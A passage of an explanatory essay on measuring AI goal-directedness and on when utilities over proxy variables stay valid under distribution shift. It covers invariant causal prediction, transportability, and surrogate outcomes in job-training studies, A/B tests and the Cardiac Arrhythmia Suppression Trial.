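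True reward is itself a function of position, so a perfect search would always find a utility that scored at least as high. In the first row, though, the search found a utility that scored 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the search can settle on a utility that is not the best, so the last column is a lower bound. The score for the true reward also rises slightly between three squares and four, which they don't explain.

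In a second experiment, a policy chose at random some of the time. When 10% of its moves were random, the score was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best-fitting utility. Both scores were close to zero once most moves were random. The score for the true reward was probably low because MEG assumes that a system makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this policy was as likely to step towards the cliff by accident as away from it.

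### What the measures leave out

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures how well a utility predicts behaviour only in the situations that arise. Two nearly identical policies can therefore get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that computing MEG under interventions might separate true goals, which still predict behaviour when the distribution changes, from goals that fit only one distribution. The table of three growers does this for a very small case, and it separates Anna from Clara but not Bruno.

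The choice of variables also affects the MEG score. The score may be misleadingly low if nobody measures the variable a system pursues, and recording a variable as two values instead of twenty can change it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore regard a score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, and a low score does not show that a system has no goal.

They also criticise the method of Kenton and colleagues for not defining what makes a variable a mechanism, although MacDermott and Everitt worked on both papers. In the example of a mouse that sees where the cheese is and walks towards it, the procedure finds an agent if the modeller labels the cheese's location as a mechanism, but finds none if the modeller treats it as an ordinary variable, even though the causal structure is the same. They add that the older method sorts systems into agents and non-agents with nothing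 in between, and that it is hard to apply in practice. In a reply to a comment on zac_kenton's forum post about *Discovering Agents*, Everitt had called the existence of practical algorithms "almost irrelevant" because he saw the main value of the work as clarifying concepts.

The criticism about labels seems right, but it doesn't affect the comparison of the three growers. We can treat the kind of wheat as an ordinary variable with an information link to Anna's decision but not to Bruno's. The soil then fails to screen off the harvest from Anna's decisions, for the same reason it failed when a grower could foresee frost. The test requires a variable, whatever its label, that the agent can observe and that changes the link between soil and harvest.

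Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally to measuring goals by behaviour. In one of their cases there is no cheese in the maze, so wandering at random is as good a way of seeking cheese as any other. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero for anything a system cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour counts as equally directed at the missing cheese. But if the score measures evidence, zero is correct, because a mouse in a maze without cheese cannot show whether it likes cheese.

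The objection about granularity is harder to answer, because one can always add another condition to the description of a goal. For example, the mouse may want cheese and olives together, and a legal right to the cheese might or might not satisfy it. Changing the maze can separate any two goals that call for different actions, but no finite series of experiments can rule out every alternative, because someone can always propose a goal that differs only in an untried situation. Behaviour can therefore narrow down which variable an agent values, but it cannot identify a single one.

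Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that a causal influence diagram of this kind has only one agent. When two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do and what it expects. An experimenter who changes a link for one mouse changes it for both, and has to work out whether a mouse is responding to the link or to its rival. Game theory has methods for such cases, but they note that the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

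### Looking inside the agent

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse engineering a neural network might reveal which variables it pursues, in a way that would remain valid when the distribution changes. In 2024 they considered this research too undeveloped to rely on.

Access to an agent's internals could provide the control that the experiment with Bruno lacked. Suppose an experimenter can find Bruno's stored belief about how wheat responds to water and alter it without saying anything to him. If the altered belief makes him close the valve, he values something beyond the soil. Changing the same belief in Clara would not affect what she does. This adapts the intervention of Kenton and colleagues by changing the agent's model of the link instead of the link itself, and it works even if the agent would never have noticed a change in the world.

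The method assumes that the agent represents the link and the outcome separately. Suppose somebody calculated that moist soil is worth 8 and dry soil 2 and wrote these numbers on a card, and a machine opens the valve according to the card. The machine contains nothing about harvests that an experimenter could alter. The person who made the card valued the harvest. Whether we attribute that goal to the machine as well depends on whether we count its origin as part of it. Kenton and colleagues count the origin for simple agents, because much of their goal-directedness often comes from the process that created them.

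Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone could read a system's goals from its internals. Different systems, or different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal by different means, so a pattern that indicates the goal in one may be absent from another. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance.

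This is weak evidence about the question. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if the two groups of networks sort the same inputs differently, the weights must contain that difference, and the classifier failed to find it. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the type of classifier may explain the failure. Running the networks on a few examples would also have revealed any such difference, whereas examining their internals would be most useful when two goals produce the same behaviour.

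Research on mice that Rajcic and Søgaard cite gives a better reason for doubt. El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity that tracks a mouse's progress through a task, and the mouse can apparently use this activity to reach its goal without representing the goal explicitly. If so, searching its brain for the proxy and the distal variable might find neither. Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to study systems in realistic simulations, though they accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

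They also argue that an agent's surroundings partly determine its goal. A mouse may be searching for cheese while representing only something yellow. A researcher who found that representation would still face the pointers problem of deciding what in the world it refers to. Watching the mouse in a maze with both white cheese and yellow wooden blocks would help more with that than studying its brain more closely.

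## Why the equivalence depends on the distribution

Moist soil is worth 8 to the grower because a good harvest is worth 10 and follows moist soil 80% of the time. The 8 combines how much the grower values a good harvest with a probability that depends on the field, so somebody who knows only the 8 can't tell how to revise it when the field changes.

A subscript e for the environment makes the dependence explicit:

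U_{S,e}(s) = Σ_t P_e(t | s) U_T(t).

A single utility over harvests therefore produces a different utility over soil in each environment, and an agent with fixed soil utilities will keep using the old one when the environment changes. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about pseudo-terminal goals applies to each environment separately, so the utility over S that best predicts an agent's decisions may differ between environments.

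### When fixed values still rank policies correctly

Let U_S hold the values calculated in the old environment, and suppose that S also screens off T in the new one. The fixed U_S remains behaviourally equivalent to the original utility if there are numbers a > 0 and b such that

E_e[U_T | s] = a·U_S(s) + b

for every value s that can occur in the new environment. To see why, average both sides over the values of S that a policy π produces there:

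E_{e,π}[U_T] = a·E_{e,π}[U_S] + b.

The policy with the higher expected U_S then also has the higher expected U_T. With two soil states, this condition requires only that moist soil remain better than dry soil.

With three soil states, two utility functions can rank the states in the same order and still favor different actions. In the earlier example, dry soil was worth 2, flooded soil 3 and moist soil 8. Suppose the grower plants on raised beds, which raise the value of flooded soil to 5 without changing the order. A sprinkler that leaves the soil moist a third of the time and dry otherwise has an expected utility of 4 with or without the beds. That is better than flooding the field under the old values, where flooding is worth 3, but worse on raised beds, where it is worth 5.

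The condition is also necessary if the grower can produce every probability distribution over the soil states. Under the old values, flooded soil is as good as a lottery with a 1/6 chance of moist soil and a 5/6 chance of dry soil. If the grower can produce both, they must also have equal expected utility under the new values, so the new value of flooded soil must lie one sixth of the way from that of dry soil to that of moist soil. The same argument applies to every other soil state, so the new values must be a positive affine transformation of the old ones.

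Most agents have less control than this and can therefore tolerate larger changes. A grower who cannot flood the field loses nothing by having the wrong value for flooded soil. If the agent can only choose between two actions, the fixed values only need to rank the better one higher.

### Five changes to the field

The table gives the correct soil utilities and the expected utility of each action, measured by the harvest, after three changes to the original field.

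| | Moist soil | Dry soil | Irrigate | Do not irrigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original field | 8 | 2 | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| Wet season | 8 | 2 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| Blight | 4 | 1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Root rot | 3 | 5 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

In the wet season, the soil is moist with probability 0.95 if the grower irrigates and 0.8 otherwise. These probabilities have changed, but the wheat responds to moisture as before, so the old soil utilities still give the correct expected utilities, 7.7 with irrigation and 6.8 without. Irrigating now gains 0.9 instead of 3.6.

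The blight halves the chance of a good harvest on either kind of soil. The fixed values still give 7.4 for irrigating and 3.8 for not irrigating. Both are twice the true figures, but the ranking is correct. Here a is 1/2 and b is 0.

The factor a matters when the grower weighs the soil against something else. Suppose each irrigation lowers utility by 2.5. Under the old values, irrigating raises the soil term by 3.6, so it is worthwhile. Under the blight it raises the term by only 1.8, so a grower who still uses the old values will irrigate and get a net utility of 1.2, when doing nothing would have yielded 1.9. If the rest of the utility function stays fixed, we can add a constant to the soil term but can't rescale it.

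For the third change, suppose the grower sows a drought-hardy wheat that is prone to root rot in moist ground. The chance of a good harvest is then 0.3 on moist soil and 0.5 on dry soil. The fixed values, 8 and 2, can be turned into the correct values, 3 and 5, only with a negative a (−1/3), so they rank moist and dry soil in the wrong order. A grower who relies on them will irrigate, expecting a utility of 7.4, but the true expected utility is 3.2, and not irrigating would have given 4.4. If the grower's utility is only over soil, the grower won't correct the mistake after poor harvests, since the soil will be moist as often as before.

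The fourth change adds an action and leaves all the old probabilities unchanged. The grower can now pump salty water from an estuary, which leaves the soil moist with probability 0.98 but reduces the chance of a good harvest to 0.1 whatever the state of the soil. Under the fixed values for soil, salty water scores 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 2 = 7.88, compared with 7.4 for fresh water. The grower therefore pumps salty water, although its expected utility over the harvest is only 1.

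Recalculating the soil utilities would correct for root rot, but not for salty water. Moist soil is worth 8 after fresh water and 1 after salty water, so it no longer has a single value. The chance of moist soil is 0.98 with salty water, 0.9 with fresh water and 0.3 with neither, and any expected utility based only on moisture either rises or falls steadily with that chance. Fresh water is the best action but has the middle chance, so no pair of soil utilities can rank the three actions correctly. The grower needs a proxy that includes the salt content of the soil.

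### Values that the data never covered

The fifth change moves the proxy to values outside the support of the old distribution. For any such value s, P(s, t) and P(s) are both zero, so their ratio, P(t | s), is undefined.

Suppose the grower's records cover three levels of soil moisture, and a new pump can raise the moisture to levels that nobody has tried. Two curves fit the records perfectly:

| Soil moisture | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
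|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility in the records | 2 | 6 | 8 | – | – | – |
| Curve that levels off | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.75 |
| Curve that peaks and falls | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Of the two curves, only the first leads a grower to run the pump at full power. More records from the same three levels would make the known values more precise, but both curves would still fit.

*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) distinguishes interpolation, which is inference within the support, from extrapolation beyond it. Interpolation needs only conventional assumptions, such as that the curve is smooth, while extrapolation also requires assumptions about how the curve continues. For example, if the relation is a straight line, data from a narrow range determine it everywhere. But data from that range can't show that the relation stays straight outside it,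 so that assumption needs some other justification.

### Utilities learned from a single environment

The wet season was harmless because the soil utilities were the true averages of the harvest utilities. Someone who infers a utility from behaviour or scores in one environment may get different numbers that fit that environment equally well.

In the ordinary season, irrigating leaves the soil moist with probability 0.9 and is worth 7.4. Values of 8 for moist soil and 2 for dry give that average, but so do 7 for moist and 11 for dry, since 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 11 = 7.4. In the wet season, when irrigating leaves the soil moist with probability 0.95, the first pair gives 7.7 and the second gives 7.2. Other pairs that average 7.4 in the ordinary season can give any figure in the wet season. For example, −7.4 for moist soil and 140.6 for dry give 0.

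*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves this in general. If a reward function depends on the current state, the action and the next state, one can change the rewards for the possible next states without changing their average for any state and action under the old transition probabilities. Wherever the new probabilities differ from the old, these changes can give the new average any value. Data that reveal only the old averages are therefore too ambiguous to guarantee anything in the new environment. Such data include the agent's optimal policies and everything else one can calculate from the expected total reward of each action. Skalse and Abate later restate the result.

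The theorem relies on rewards being flexible enough that moist soil can have one value after irrigation and another after rain. If the same two soil values had to account for both actions, they would also have to give 3.8 for not irrigating, and the only solution would be 8 and 2. The paper acknowledges that the result depends on letting rewards vary with the next state, and suggests combining data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity. In the example, seeing irrigation in both seasons would provide a second equation for the two unknowns.

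### Why a causal link might stay the same

A fixed proxy utility is safe if the probability of the outcome given the proxy stays the same when other things change. The usual reason to expect this is causal. Wheat's response to moisture depends on its biology, which a change in the rainfall or the valve should not affect. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo's work in 1944. Economists call equations autonomous if replacing one leaves the others unchanged, a property also called modularity.

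The reverse probability, that the soil was moist given a good harvest, does depend on the season. If the grower irrigates half the time, 86% of good harvests come from moist soil in the ordinary season and 97% in the wet season, although the wheat is the same in both.

Sometimes the stable link runs from the outcome to the proxy. The absent landowner from an earlier example reads a report on the harvest that is right 90% of the time, and values a favourable report at 11.25 and an unfavourable one at −1.25. Those values depend only on the accuracy of the report. After the salty water, a favourable report arrives with probability 0.18, so the expected value is 0.18 × 11.25 − 0.82 × 1.25 = 1, which is correct. The landowner's values also stay correct after the blight and the root rot. They become wrong if the accuracy of the report changes, for instance because the grower bribes the person who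 writes it. Bribery doesn't affect whether the values assigned to moisture are correct, but root rot makes them wrong.

### Invariant causal prediction

If causal links are stable, one might find them by looking for stability. This is the method of Peters and colleagues, known as invariant causal prediction. It uses data from several environments, which may differ in ways that nobody has recorded. Their basic model for a target variable Y is

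Y = μ + γ·X + ε,

where X is a list of possible predictors, μ is a constant, and the coefficients γ are zero except for some set of predictors. The noise ε has to be independent of the predictors in that set and have the same distribution in every environment. The predictors themselves may be distributed in any way. Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of Y form such a set, provided that no environment interferes with Y itself.

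The method tests every possible set of predictors for this invariance and keeps only the variables that appear in every set that passes. The grower's two seasons illustrate the logic, though their variables are binary and so don't fit the linear model. Assume the grower irrigates half the time.

| Predictors | Chance of a good harvest, ordinary season | Chance of a good harvest, wet season | Same? |
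|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.725 | No |
| Valve (open, closed) | 0.74, 0.38 | 0.77, 0.68 | No |
| Soil (moist, dry) | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | Yes |
| Valve and soil | 0.8 on moist, 0.2 on dry | 0.8 on moist, 0.2 on dry | Yes |

Two sets pass, and soil moisture is the only variable in both. The valve also causes good harvests, but only indirectly, so its relation to the harvest changes with the rain.

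If the tests wrongly reject a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the method picks out only true causes with probability at least 95%, though it may miss some. With a single environment it picks out none, because there is nothing to compare and even the empty set passes. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes the method can identify.

The guarantee covers only the environments in the data. Data from the two seasons can't rule out root rot next year, which would affect the harvest directly. The method's test is also stricter than the affine condition. If the blight struck in one of the two seasons, the chance of a good harvest on moist soil would be 0.8 in one season and 0.4 in the other, so soil moisture would fail the test. But the fixed soil utilities would still rank the grower's actions correctly.

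*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) points out that if some direct causes of an outcome are missing from the data, the relation between the outcome and the recorded causes can shift even though the mechanism for the outcome is unchanged. In the root rot example, anyone who recorded the variety of wheat would find that the grower has switched varieties and that each variety responds to moisture as it always has. If the grower instead buys unlabelled seed of which a share q is the drought-hardy kind, the chance of a good harvest is 0.8 − 0.5q on moist soil and 0.2 + 0.3q on dry soil. The ranking of the two soils reverses when q passes 75%, which the grower could not foresee from records of years in which q stayed near 10%.

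Searching for invariance is also slow, because even thirty predictors form about a billion possible sets. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that no algorithm can avoid this difficulty in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Even deciding whether a non-trivial invariant set exists is NP-hard with only two environments and linear relations. They add that the method of Peters and colleagues often returns the empty set when the environments differ too little.

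A predictor that passes the test may still be a poor one. Gu and colleagues give the example of telling cows from camels in photographs. In one environment, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand, and in another the figure is 70%. An invariant model has to ignore the background and use only the animal's shape. This protects it if all the cows move to the sand, but wastes useful information wherever the background correctly indicates the animal more than half the time. They therefore propose penalising each variable according to how much its predictions vary between environments. The size of the penalty can be set to give any compromise between the most accurate model for the existing data and the causal one. The calculation is fast only under additional conditions. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) likewise notes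 that invariance limits a model's error after certain shifts but does not make the error small. In practice, people rarely have the causal knowledge to say which set of variables is invariant and must choose among several candidates.

Nastl and Hardt ran the largest test discussed here of whether causal predictors work better in practice. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), they compared models that used every available feature with models that used only the features they judged to be causes of the target, on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, both in the training domains and in new ones. Their accuracy also fell no further than the causal models' did when the domain changed. Adding features that were effects of the target to the causal models improved their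 accuracy in new domains.

Nastl and Hardt say their results cast doubt on whether the theory's assumptions are realistic, not on the theory itself. In theory, the causal model has the smallest worst-case error over all possible interventions on the features if the data contain every direct cause of the target. Their strictest selections of features probably left out many causes. For predicting deaths in hospital, the strictest one kept five of 7,491 features. But a broader selection of 1,445 also did worse than the full set, so missing causes may not be the whole explanation. In simulations, the causal model did better only after a strong shift.

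These results are about forecasting, but a utility function guides action. In one of the tasks, high blood pressure helps to predict diabetes because diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure. An agent meant to prevent diabetes but given a utility over blood pressure would hand out blood pressure tablets, and blood pressure would stop being informative about diabetes. Agents that optimise a proxy tend to cause strong distribution shifts themselves, and causal knowledge should help most under such shifts.

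### Transportability

One can also state in advance which links one believes are stable, rather than search for them, and work out what follows. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call a causal effect transportable if experiments in one population and passive observations in a second determine the effect in the second.

A selection diagram is a causal graph that represents the differences between two populations with an extra node pointing into each variable whose mechanism may differ. For the wet season, the extra node points into the soil, and for the blight or the root rot, it points into the harvest. Leaving out a variable's extra node means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both populations. If every variable has an extra node, nothing learned in the first population carries over to the second.

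*Transportability without Graphs* (2025) calls a set of variables s-admissible if it makes the outcome independent of the extra nodes. This is the same screening-off condition, with the environment in place of the policy. For example, someone who knows the state of the soil learns nothing more about the harvest from hearing which season it is. A proxy that screens off the outcome from both the policy and the environment has the same U_S under every policy and in every environment.

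For the grower, the new chance of a good harvest is

P*(good | irrigate) = Σ_s P(good | s) P*(s | irrigate),

where the star marks the new season. This gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. The first factor comes from the old data and the second from the new. Pearl and Bareinboim derive a similar formula for a biological marker that lies between a drug and a disease. Because their drug also affects the disease directly, the first factor has to depend on the drug as well as the marker.

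A proxy for the stable variable may not be stable itself. In another of their examples, a treatment's effect depends on age, but researchers who haven't recorded age use language proficiency instead. People with the same proficiency may be much older in New York than in Los Angeles, so the effect at a given proficiency can differ between the cities even if the effect at a given age is the same in both.

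The grower would have the same problem with the colour of the soil. If 90% of the dark soil in one field is moist, dark soil is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4. Peat is dark even when dry, so in a peaty field perhaps only half the dark soil is moist. Dark soil is then worth 5, although the wheat responds to moisture as before.

Data on the observed variables may not show which kind of difference exists. If a new field has more dark soil than the old one, it could be wetter or it could contain more peat. The grower should expect better harvests if the field is wetter but not if it has more peat, and a record of soil colours would look the same either way. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion and not a statistical one, so the assumption that a mechanism is stable has to come from knowledge of how the populations differ. Given a selection diagram, a complete procedure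 can decide whether a causal effect is transportable, but it cannot check whether the diagram is right.

Later work uses the same assumptions to combine data from several environments. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives an example in which passive observations from one environment and experiments from another together determine the value of an action in a third. The experiments involve a variable that nobody can manipulate in the third environment. A grower could similarly learn how the valve affects the soil on one farm and how the soil affects the wheat on another, if both relationships also hold on the grower's own farm.

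*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) lists the standard theory's assumptions: the two populations have the same variables and causal graph, an intervention means the same thing in both, and the analyst knows which mechanisms differ. The salty water violates the assumption about interventions if the model records only whether the grower irrigated, because irrigating no longer means what it meant in the old data.

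When the data and the diagram don't determine an effect, they may still limit it to a range. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) develops methods for calculating such bounds. According to the paper, these methods apply to a narrow class of problems, since someone has to specify a graph, which is hard to do for text or images. Bounds can be enough for choosing an action. If the chance of a good harvest in a new field is between 0.5 and 0.9 on moist soil and between 0.1 and 0.4 on dry soil, moist soil is certainly better. The old values of 8 and 2 may then be inaccurate measures of the harvest's worth, but irrigating with fresh water will still rank above leaving the valve closed.

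## Surrogate outcomes in medicine and economics

Medical researchers and economists often measure an early outcome, called a surrogate outcome, because they can't wait for the late one. A cancer trial may record tumour size instead of survival, and a study of class sizes may record test scores instead of adult earnings. Sometimes researchers eventually measure the late outcome too, and can check whether the surrogate led them to the right conclusion. Both fields therefore have real data for testing the rewriting of utility over one variable as utility over another.

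### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate index

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first statistical criterion for a surrogate. Let D be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the late outcome. S qualifies if the treatment gives no further information about T once S is known:

P(T | S, D) = P(T | S).

Test scores screen off class size from adult earnings if earnings are independent of class size given test scores. This condition would fail if children in smaller classes also learned social skills that raise adult earnings but don't show up in test scores.

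Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use the criterion to estimate late effects from two sets of data. An experiment records each person's treatment and surrogates, but not the late outcome. A historical sample records the surrogates and the late outcome, but not the treatment. Both may also record characteristics X that the treatment cannot affect, such as age. The surrogate index is the average late outcome in the historical sample for people with given surrogates and characteristics:

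μ(s, x) = E[T | S = s, X = x].

If utility is simply the amount of T, this is the rewritten utility U_S, with X added to the proxy. In a randomised experiment, the estimate takes three steps:

1. Fit μ to the historical sample, for instance by a regression of T on S and X.
2. Use it to predict the late outcome of everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average in the treatment group.

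Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the historical sample each extra point in maths goes with a 0.4 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with 0.2. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, the estimated effect on finishing school is 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6 percentage points.

The third step is valid if the experiment assigned treatment at random. If treatment was random only among people with the same X, the comparison must also adjust for X. The other two steps need one assumption each, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy is Prentice's criterion, applied within the experiment. Comparability requires that P(T | S, X) be the same in both samples and that the historical sample cover every combination of surrogates and characteristics that occurs in the experiment. Comparability is the stable link between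 proxy and outcome that a fixed proxy utility needs when the environment changes. Athey and colleagues note that earlier work on surrogates relied on comparability without stating it.

They also prove that data of this kind cannot refute the assumptions. Nobody in either sample has both a treatment and a late outcome on record, so we cannot see whether the treatment still matters once the surrogate is known.

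Using several surrogates makes surrogacy more plausible. Suppose a company uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases, and its historical data come from informative advertisements. A clickbait advertisement would attract many clicks from people uninterested in the product, so the index would wrongly predict more sales. Adding the time people spend on the website reduces the error, because uninterested visitors soon leave. Using several tests likewise limits the damage when a school teaches to one of them.

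### How large the error is when an assumption fails

Athey and colleagues derive formulas for the error in terms of the surrogate score ρ(s), the probability that a unit in the experiment with surrogate value s received the treatment. If a grower irrigates half of all fields at random, the score is 0.75 for moist soil and 0.125 for dry soil.

When surrogacy fails but comparability holds, the true effect minus the estimated effect is

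4 Σ_s P(s) ρ(s) (1 − ρ(s)) × (E[T | s, treated] − E[T | s, untreated]).

This version of the formula leaves out X and contains a 4 because it assumes that half the participants receive the treatment. In the example where leaf fungus infects half of irrigated fields, we can measure T by its utility. Moist soil is then worth 4 in irrigated fields and 8 in rain-fed fields, while dry soil is worth 1 and 2 respectively. Historical records with the same mixture of fields would give an average of 5 for moist soil and 1.875 for dry soil, so the index predicts that irrigation gains 1.875. Irrigation actually loses 0.1, and the formula gives the actual effect minus the predicted one, −1.975.

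The error is small if the treatment makes little difference to the outcome at any given value of the surrogate, or if who received the treatment can be predicted almost perfectly from the surrogate. In the second case, the historical average for each surrogate value comes almost entirely from either treated or untreated people, so it already includes most of the treatment's other effects.

When comparability fails but surrogacy holds, the true effect minus the estimated effect is

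4 Σ_s P(s) (ρ(s) − ½) × (E_new[T | s] − E_old[T | s]).

For the wheat with root rot, the old records predict that irrigation gains 3.6, but it actually loses 1.2, and the formula gives the difference, −4.8. The errors cancel, however, if the outcome differs between the samples by the same amount at every value of the surrogate. If hail made every harvest worth 1 less, whatever the soil, the old records would still give the correct effect of irrigation, because treated and untreated fields would lose the same amount.

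Dropping either of these assumptions leaves every possible effect consistent with the data if the late outcome can be any number. If the outcome instead has a fixed range, as a chance of employment does, the data do limit the possible effects, but the limits can be wide.

### Nine years of job training in six quarters

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues for Independence, a 1980s Californian programme that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and followed them for 36 quarters (nine years). Over that period, the programme raised the average share of people in work by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

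Athey and colleagues set aside the late outcomes in Riverside to imitate missing data. Their historical sample was 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and they ignored who had been in the programme. The surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters. The table compares the index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will last. Both are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

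| Quarters of data | Naive estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 (1.3) | 1.1 (0.3) |
| 3 | 10.4 (1.1) | 4.2 (0.4) |
| 6 | 11.7 (1.0) | 6.1 (0.6) |
| 12 | 10.8 (1.0) | 6.5 (0.7) |
| 24 | 8.5 (1.0) | 6.4 (0.9) |
| 36 | 6.4 (1.0) | 5.8 (0.9) |

After six quarters, the naive estimate is nearly twice the true effect because the programme's early gains later faded. The index accounts for this fading because people at the other sites who had early jobs often lost them later. For employment, the index gives an effect of 6.1, close to the 6.4 measured over nine years. For earnings, it gives $239 a quarter, compared with a measured $249.

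Athey and colleagues report that the index also reduces the standard error for employment by 35%, though the rounded errors, 0.6 with the index and 1.2 without it, suggest a larger reduction. The index is more precise because it replaces each person's actual late outcome with an average, which removes chance variation that the surrogates can't predict. But the standard error is valid only if the index is right. With one quarter of data, the index estimate is 1.1 with a standard error of only 0.3, but the true effect is almost six times as large.

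Because the researchers had the hidden data, they could also test the two assumptions. To test surrogacy, they checked whether being in the programme still predicted long-run employment in Riverside after controlling for the surrogates. It did with three quarters of surrogate data, but with six quarters the remaining difference was 0.4 percentage points (standard error 0.8), so surrogacy passed. Comparability failed, because long-run employment was 1.1 points lower in Riverside than at the other sites (standard error 0.4) for people with the same six quarters of surrogates and the same characteristics.

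The index may have worked anyway, because the test is designed to detect a uniform difference between the sites, and such a difference cancels out when treated and untreated people are compared, as described above. Comparability would fail in a harmful way if early jobs were worth more in Riverside than elsewhere, but the test isn't designed to detect that. When Athey and colleagues dropped the comparability assumption, the six-quarter data were consistent with any effect from −7.6 to 19.4 points. When they dropped surrogacy instead, the range was −18.6 to 12.4.

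The study is also a fairly easy case. All four sites ran versions of one programme in one state, though Riverside pushed people to take any job and the others put more weight on training. The surrogates include early values of the outcome itself, and the first six quarters make up a sixth of the 36-quarter average. Athey and colleagues point out that an index with all 36 quarters should reproduce the experimental result exactly, but their table gives 5.8 instead of 6.4. They don't explain the gap, which is well within the margin of error.

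"The Surrogate Index" proposes that researchers build a library of surrogate indices, recording which early measurements have predicted which long-term outcomes. A future job training study could then use the index based on six quarters of employment data, with some evidence that it predicts long-term employment.

### Decisions at online companies

Online companies use surrogates on a much larger scale. An A/B test randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product, and the largest companies run more than 10,000 of these tests a year. Most tests last no more than a few weeks, but the companies care about results over months or years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes what the industry has learned, drawing on a one-day workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

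The workshop participants mostly wanted to know whether a surrogate leads to the right decision about launching a change, which is a weaker requirement than estimating the change's effect correctly. Simple surrogates do well by this standard. Sigerson and colleagues cite a study of 200 A/B tests at Netflix by Zhang and colleagues (2024), in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of tests. The surrogate was an early reading of the long-term metric itself, and the participants agreed that more elaborate indices often fail to beat it.

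A figure of 95% is less impressive if most tests find nothing worth launching. If only one change in ten deserved a launch, a company that never launched anything would make the right decision 90% of the time. So agreement alone doesn't show how many good changes a surrogate misses. Two months is also short compared with the nine years in California.

The workshop's participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, and that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make interesting stories. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. But Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies usually stop tests that go badly, so they have little long-run data on harmful changes.

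Most of the known cases in which a short test would favour the version that does worse in the long run involve changes to quality. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking of posts for a random group of users. The terms that mattered most were those that penalised clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After one month the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. In another test, Facebook sent people only the notifications it considered relevant. They spent less time on the site than the control group at first, but more after a year.

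A permanent change to a product also violates the surrogacy condition almost by definition. The change keeps affecting users after the test ends, so its whole effect cannot pass through what was measured in the first two weeks. The early surrogate may still predict the late effect well if we also assume that users keep responding in the same way.

A surrogate can also mislead when a hidden cause affects both it and the long-term outcome. People with more free time use a site more both now and later, so the correlation between current and later use overstates what the company would gain by getting people to visit this week. A 21-month experiment on the number of advertisements on the music service Pandora showed that several methods that rely on observational data were often biased, and some gave the wrong sign for the effect.

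Optimising a surrogate can also destroy its link with the outcome. One participant described a company that finds a correlation between use of its site on day 7 and use on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Use on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict use on day 60 as it did in the earlier data.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from cardiology. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, doctors were widely prescribing several drugs that suppress these beats, expecting that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

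The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this expectation. Patients first took the drugs openly. If a drug suppressed a patient's irregular beats, the patient was then randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo. The treatment had therefore already improved the surrogate in everyone in the main comparison. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after patients had been in the trial for an average of ten months.

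| | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

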